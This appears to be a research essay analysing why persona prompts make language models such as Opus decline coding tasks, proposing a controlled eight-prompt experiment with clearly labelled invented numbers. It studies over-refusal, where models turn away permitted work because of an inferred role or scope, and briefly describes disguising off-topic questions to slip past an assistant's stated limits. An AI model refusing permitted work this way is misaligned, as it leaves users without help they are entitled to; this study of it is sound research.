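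Implied scope could account for Linnea's twelve refusals and for the extra refusals under the ordinary tax accountant persona. In the reply that Salomon and colleagues quote, Opus suggests that the user has "the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk", meaning a person who can't program or a service that doesn't handle programming. Implied scope fits less well with the 43 replies in which Opus gave a disclaimer and then wrote the code, because a model that treated coding as off limits would have little reason to write any. It fits ChatGPT-3.5's exam refusals even less well, because "a physically disabled person" doesn't suggest any particular service.

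Models do sometimes infer limits of this kind. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants for purposes such as banking help and travel booking, and sent each one 3,351 short exam questions on unrelated subjects. Many models answered questions they should have declined. Llama 3.1 8B declined 25% of the questions and Llama 3.3 70B declined 70%. The researchers also had a model disguise the questions, for example by presenting a fraction as a transaction in a compliance audit. Llama 3.3 70B declined 4% of the disguised questions.

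The main results measure how well models obey a written limit, because the prompts stated the limits outright. The prompt for the assistant BankHelper listed forbidden behaviour, including giving unrelated information, and supplied a sentence for refusing anything outside its scope. A model that answers anatomy questions as a banking assistant is therefore breaking a stated rule, which is not clear evidence against implied scope.

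In a smaller, more relevant experiment from the same study, Lei and colleagues divided the prompts into eight blocks and added them one at a time. Judging by the headings, the first block gives only the assistant's role. For BankHelper, it lists balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions. It rules out transactions and financial, tax or legal advice, but contains no instruction to refuse other subjects. The table shows how often five open models declined.

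| Model | Off-topic, first block only | On-topic, first block only | Difference | Off-topic, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 88.9% | 9.4% | 79.5 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.8% | 21.0% | 63.8 | 94.7% |
| Phi-4 | 44.4% | 4.1% | 40.3 | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4% | 0.5% | 17.9 | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.8% | 23.0% | 6.8 | 82.3% |

The differences are rough, because the on-topic and off-topic questions came from different sources. Still, Mistral and Gemma declined most off-topic questions when the prompt gave little more than a job description. Qwen declined them only slightly more often than the questions it was supposed to answer. The assistants had no life stories, so there was little character to act out. Implied scope can therefore produce refusals at least as often as Linnea's prompt did, and its effect varies enough between models to produce a contrast like the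 one between Opus and GPT-5.5.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, so a difference between the documents might explain the contrast. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions conflict, models should follow the "letter and spirit" of those with higher authority. A developer's prompt outranks a user's request, so GPT-5.5 could have inferred a library-only limit from the spirit of Linnea's prompt.

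Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that being helpful is different from naively following instructions. It asks Claude to give appropriate weight to everyone involved, to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that deploy it, and not to help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way".

These general principles don't explain why the two models differed. They leave room for judgement in a case like Linnea's, and if they predict any difference, it is the opposite of what happened, because the model that hedged was the one whose developer warns against hedging. The documents also describe aims that the models may not meet. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star".

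With the full prompts in *OffTopicEval*, GPT-5 declined 98.4% of the undisguised off-topic questions, so OpenAI's models don't simply ignore limits. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 95.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 7.9%, which shows that two models from the same company can differ far more than two from rival companies. When the questions were disguised, Opus 4.1 declined 95.2% and GPT-5 declined 63.4%. These models are older than those in the librarian study, and their prompts stated the limit. Opus 4.8 may infer a limit that GPT-5.5 would follow only if the prompt stated it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

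### The word or the person

The word "librarian" may also make certain phrases more likely through word association alone. In ordinary text, the word probably appears more often near "I can help you find" than near a finished program. A model could learn this pattern and write "I'm not a programmer" without representing a person with a past, a set of skills and a reason to decline.

Salomon and colleagues gave Linnea a biography partly to rule this out. They argue that a model may simply react to keywords in a job title, but can respond to a fully described person only by inferring how that person would behave. This claim is too strong, because a biography also contains keywords and may strengthen the association instead of replacing it.

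A better test would change the facts about Linnea but keep the word that states her identity. One version of the prompt would add that she wrote her library's catalogue software. A model that infers what she can do should then stop saying that she can't program. However, the word "software" is associated with code, so it could remove the disclaimers on its own. To check for this, a second version should say that she shares an office with the people who wrote the software, which keeps the programming words without giving her the skill. If the disclaimers disappear only in the first version, the model is using a fact about her.

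The existing evidence is mixed. Gemma 7B refused far more often as a "black person" than as an "african-american person", which suggests that it was reacting to the words. The tax evader persona also made models more cautious, as if the mention of a crime mattered more than the character. But Kimi-K2.6 learned a preference for spreadsheet work from stories in which only the characters' body language expressed it, which is hard to explain as a link between words.

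The librarian's behaviour would still count as trait generalisation if word association caused it, but that would undercut the stronger claim that the model reasons about a character. Developers who want to change the behaviour can replace the job title if the word is responsible, but they need to tell the model more about Linnea if it is reasoning about her.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant detail

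A model's behaviour may also change because the prompt contains text that has nothing to do with the task. *Principled Personas* found that irrelevant names and favourite colours lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case, and the paper's remedies worked only for the largest models.

Their measure makes the models look somewhat more sensitive than they are, because it keeps only the worst result in a group of personas. Suppose a name changes whether the model is right on 10% of 500 questions, and gains and losses are equally likely. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of

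√(0.10 / 500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

If scores for the study's twelve names vary independently, the lowest will on average be about 2.3 points below the baseline, even if no name is harmful in itself. A drop of almost 30 points is far too large to be explained by such random variation, so some of the sensitivity must be real.

If irrelevant detail is the cause, a biography with no occupation should change the decline rate about as much as Linnea's does. The changes also shouldn't fit the persona, and they should often reverse when someone rewords the text. Irrelevant detail could explain both the smaller gaps between demographic personas and why different models refused under different professions.

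It can't easily explain Linnea's disclaimers, which suit her profession, but it may still explain why the code Opus did return was slightly worse than its baseline. *Principled Personas* measured correct answers, not how often a model declined, so it supports the general point better than any claim about refusals.

### Differences between models

Models may also differ in how strongly they keep their own habits when they play a role. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) separated the model's influence from the persona's by having five open models take turns playing the same 43 personas. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each prompt contained a display name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. The models wrote 145,090 posts and comments in a simulated network.

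The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the persona and the model behind each text from its words and letter sequences. It identified the persona 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance, and the model 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It still identified the model 90% of the time on personas it hadn't seen in training. When the researchers averaged the texts for each pairing of model and persona, each average was usually most similar to that of the same model playing a different persona. For example, gpt-oss-20b favoured phrases such as "audit trail" whichever persona it was playing.

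So a persona leaves a clear trace, but a model's own style is easier to recognise. The trace was also stronger in some models than in others, with the classifier identifying the persona at 9 times the chance rate in Qwen's texts and 22 times in Gemma's. That resembles the librarian contrast, although the models may have copied part of the trace from the samples of the persona's writing in their prompts. The study measured wording, not whether a model would decline a task, and none of its models had more than 32 billion parameters.

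Opus's result in the librarian study may be due to more training in role-play, or Opus may treat persona text more like an instruction. Salomon and colleagues mention both possibilities and point out that they predict the same result. GPT-5.5 did respond to its system prompt, cutting its visible text by 25% under Ron's prompt, which includes the remark about short code. It seems to have followed a description of behaviour but changed little in response to an identity without one.

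Hidden reasoning could also matter. With no persona, GPT-5.5 returned an average of 1,569 characters for 1,208 billed tokens (about 1.3 characters per token), while Opus returned 3,472 characters for 1,272 tokens (about 2.7). This gap may partly reflect how each company divides text into tokens, but billed tokens can also include text the user never sees. GPT-5.5 may therefore have reasoned at length before answering, while Opus reasoned less or not at all. If so, the study compared two reasoning settings as well as two models.

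Reasoning can considerably change how often a model refuses. Lei and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3 that can run with or without reasoning. Turning reasoning on reduced off-topic refusals in all five, including from 98.6% to 60.5% in the 14B model and from 96.5% to 37.9% in the 32B model. For two other sizes, Alibaba had released separate reasoning and non-reasoning versions, and the reasoning versions refused more often. So reasoning doesn't always make a model more willing to answer, and training can also affect the result.

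Role-play training or less reasoning might explain why Opus and GPT-5.5 behaved differently, but neither explanation identifies what Opus was responding to in Linnea's prompt. Either could make a model act on an inferred character, an inferred limit or a familiar word. If role-play training is responsible for the difference, Opus should speak in character more than GPT-5.5 even when the persona suits the task. If less reasoning is responsible, the difference should shrink when both models use comparable reasoning settings.

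### Eight prompts

Salomon and colleagues propose a follow-up that would register definitions of disclaimers and refusals in advance, test several non-programmer personas on several models from each company, and compare personas with and without a cue sentence. It would show whether the result holds beyond Linnea and whether cue sentences explain results like Ron's. It would not separate implied scope from an inferred character, because both explanations predict the same refusals.

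Adding an explicit permission would help separate them. The experiment would cross three features of the system prompt, each present or absent, which gives eight prompts:

- *Identity.* When present, the prompt contains the biography of someone with a particular occupation and doesn't mention the measured behaviour. When absent, it contains an equally long biography with a name, a home town and a favourite colour but no occupation. This controls for length and irrelevant detail.
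- *Cue sentence.* "You usually send programming questions to someone else."
- *Permission.* "You may be asked to do any task."

The permission removes the developer's supposed restriction to library questions, but Linnea is still a librarian who can't program. If the model declined because of that restriction, it should now write the code, whereas if it declined because Linnea can't program, it still has a reason to decline.

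The tasks should include some that lie outside the job but within the person's ability, such as the pancake recipe. To establish what counts as in character before the experiment, people who haven't seen any replies should judge how likely someone in each occupation is to do each task.

The researchers should also define the measures beforehand. They should count separately how often the model declines the task, disclaims skill while doing it, and merely speaks as the character. They should score the quality of any work the model returns separately. For each refusal, raters who don't know which prompt produced it should record whether the model cites the service's purpose, the character's limits or a safety concern.

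With 20 occupations and 40 tasks, the design is large but practical. Four prompts include an identity, which makes 80 versions, and the four without one can serve every occupation. Testing 84 prompts on 40 tasks with six models and three wordings takes

84 × 40 × 6 × 3 = 60,480 replies

Using a new wording for each of the three runs also controls for phrasing. Each request needs a fresh conversation, because earlier answers can affect later ones. In one of Lei and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 declined 99.6% of off-topic questions at first but only 53.0% just after it had answered a disguised one.

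### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we tell one model that it is a librarian and give it coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks it would decline under each explanation, if that explanation were the only one at work and the prompt had no cue sentence. All the percentages are invented. "Neither" means that the biography names no occupation and the prompt gives no permission.

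| Explanation | Neither | Identity | Permission | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied scope | 2 | 22 | 2 | 2 | −20 |
| Inferred character | 2 | 22 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Word association | 2 | 22 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Irrelevant detail | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Cue sentence only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Here the interaction is how much the permission changes the effect of the identity:

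interaction = (both − permission) − (identity − neither)

For implied scope, this is (2 − 2) − (22 − 2) = −20, because the permission removes the whole effect. For an inferred character, it is (22 − 2) − (22 − 2) = 0. Irrelevant detail also gives zero, but because the librarian's biography has no more effect than the biography without an occupation.

Real results would probably be a mixture. Suppose the eight prompts gave these rates:

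| Cue sentence | Permission | Without identity | With identity | Effect of identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3% | 23% | +20 |
| No | Yes | 2% | 10% | +8 |
| Yes | No | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| Yes | Yes | 28% | 36% | +8 |

Without the cue sentence, the interaction is 8 − 20 = −12 percentage points. On the simplest reading, implied scope accounts for about 12 of the 20 points, and something else, such as an inferred character, accounts for the other 8.

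Without any identity, the cue sentence raises the decline rate from 3% to 35%. But the identity adds 20 points whether or not the cue is there, so the cue can't explain the identity's effect. If the identity had made a difference only alongside the cue, the model would have been amplifying a stated behaviour, which isn't trait generalisation.

The cue also helps check how the model interprets the permission. A model might take "you may be asked to do any task" as an order to do every task and drop in-character refusals too, which would make implied scope look more important than it is. In the invented results, the permission reduces declining under the cue alone by only a fifth, from 35% to 28%, but reduces the effect of the identity by more than half. A general order to comply would probably have reduced both by similar proportions.

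### Counting tasks instead of replies

The analysis should treat each task as one unit, because repeated replies to the same task tend to be alike. The researchers would calculate the interaction for each task from its own decline rates, then average the results. Suppose the average is −12 points and the standard deviation between tasks is 30 points. With 40 tasks, the standard error is 30 / √40, or 4.7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −22 to −2. With only 12 tasks, as in the librarian study, the interval would run from about −31 to +7, so the same average would be compatible with no interaction.

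A claim about occupations in general needs the same treatment. If 19 of the 20 occupations had no effect and librarians had a huge one, averaging over tasks could hide that the result depends on one job. The statistical model should therefore let effects vary between occupations as well as between tasks. An average over Opus and GPT-5.5 would describe neither, so the results for each AI model should stay separate at first.

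The researchers also need to decide in advance whether to measure effects in percentage points or in odds. In the invented results, the identity adds 20 points with or without the cue, so the two don't interact on that scale. But going from 3% to 23% multiplies the odds of declining by 9.7, while going from 35% to 55% multiplies them by only 2.3. A standard logistic regression, which works with odds, would therefore give a strong negative interaction. Percentage points are easier to justify here, because they measure how many more users the chatbot turns away.

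Including the permission can't show whether the model is responding to an inferred character or a word association, because the prompt still contains both the librarian and the word "librarian". To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would keep the permission and compare a prompt in which Linnea wrote the catalogue software with one in which she only shares an office with its programmers.
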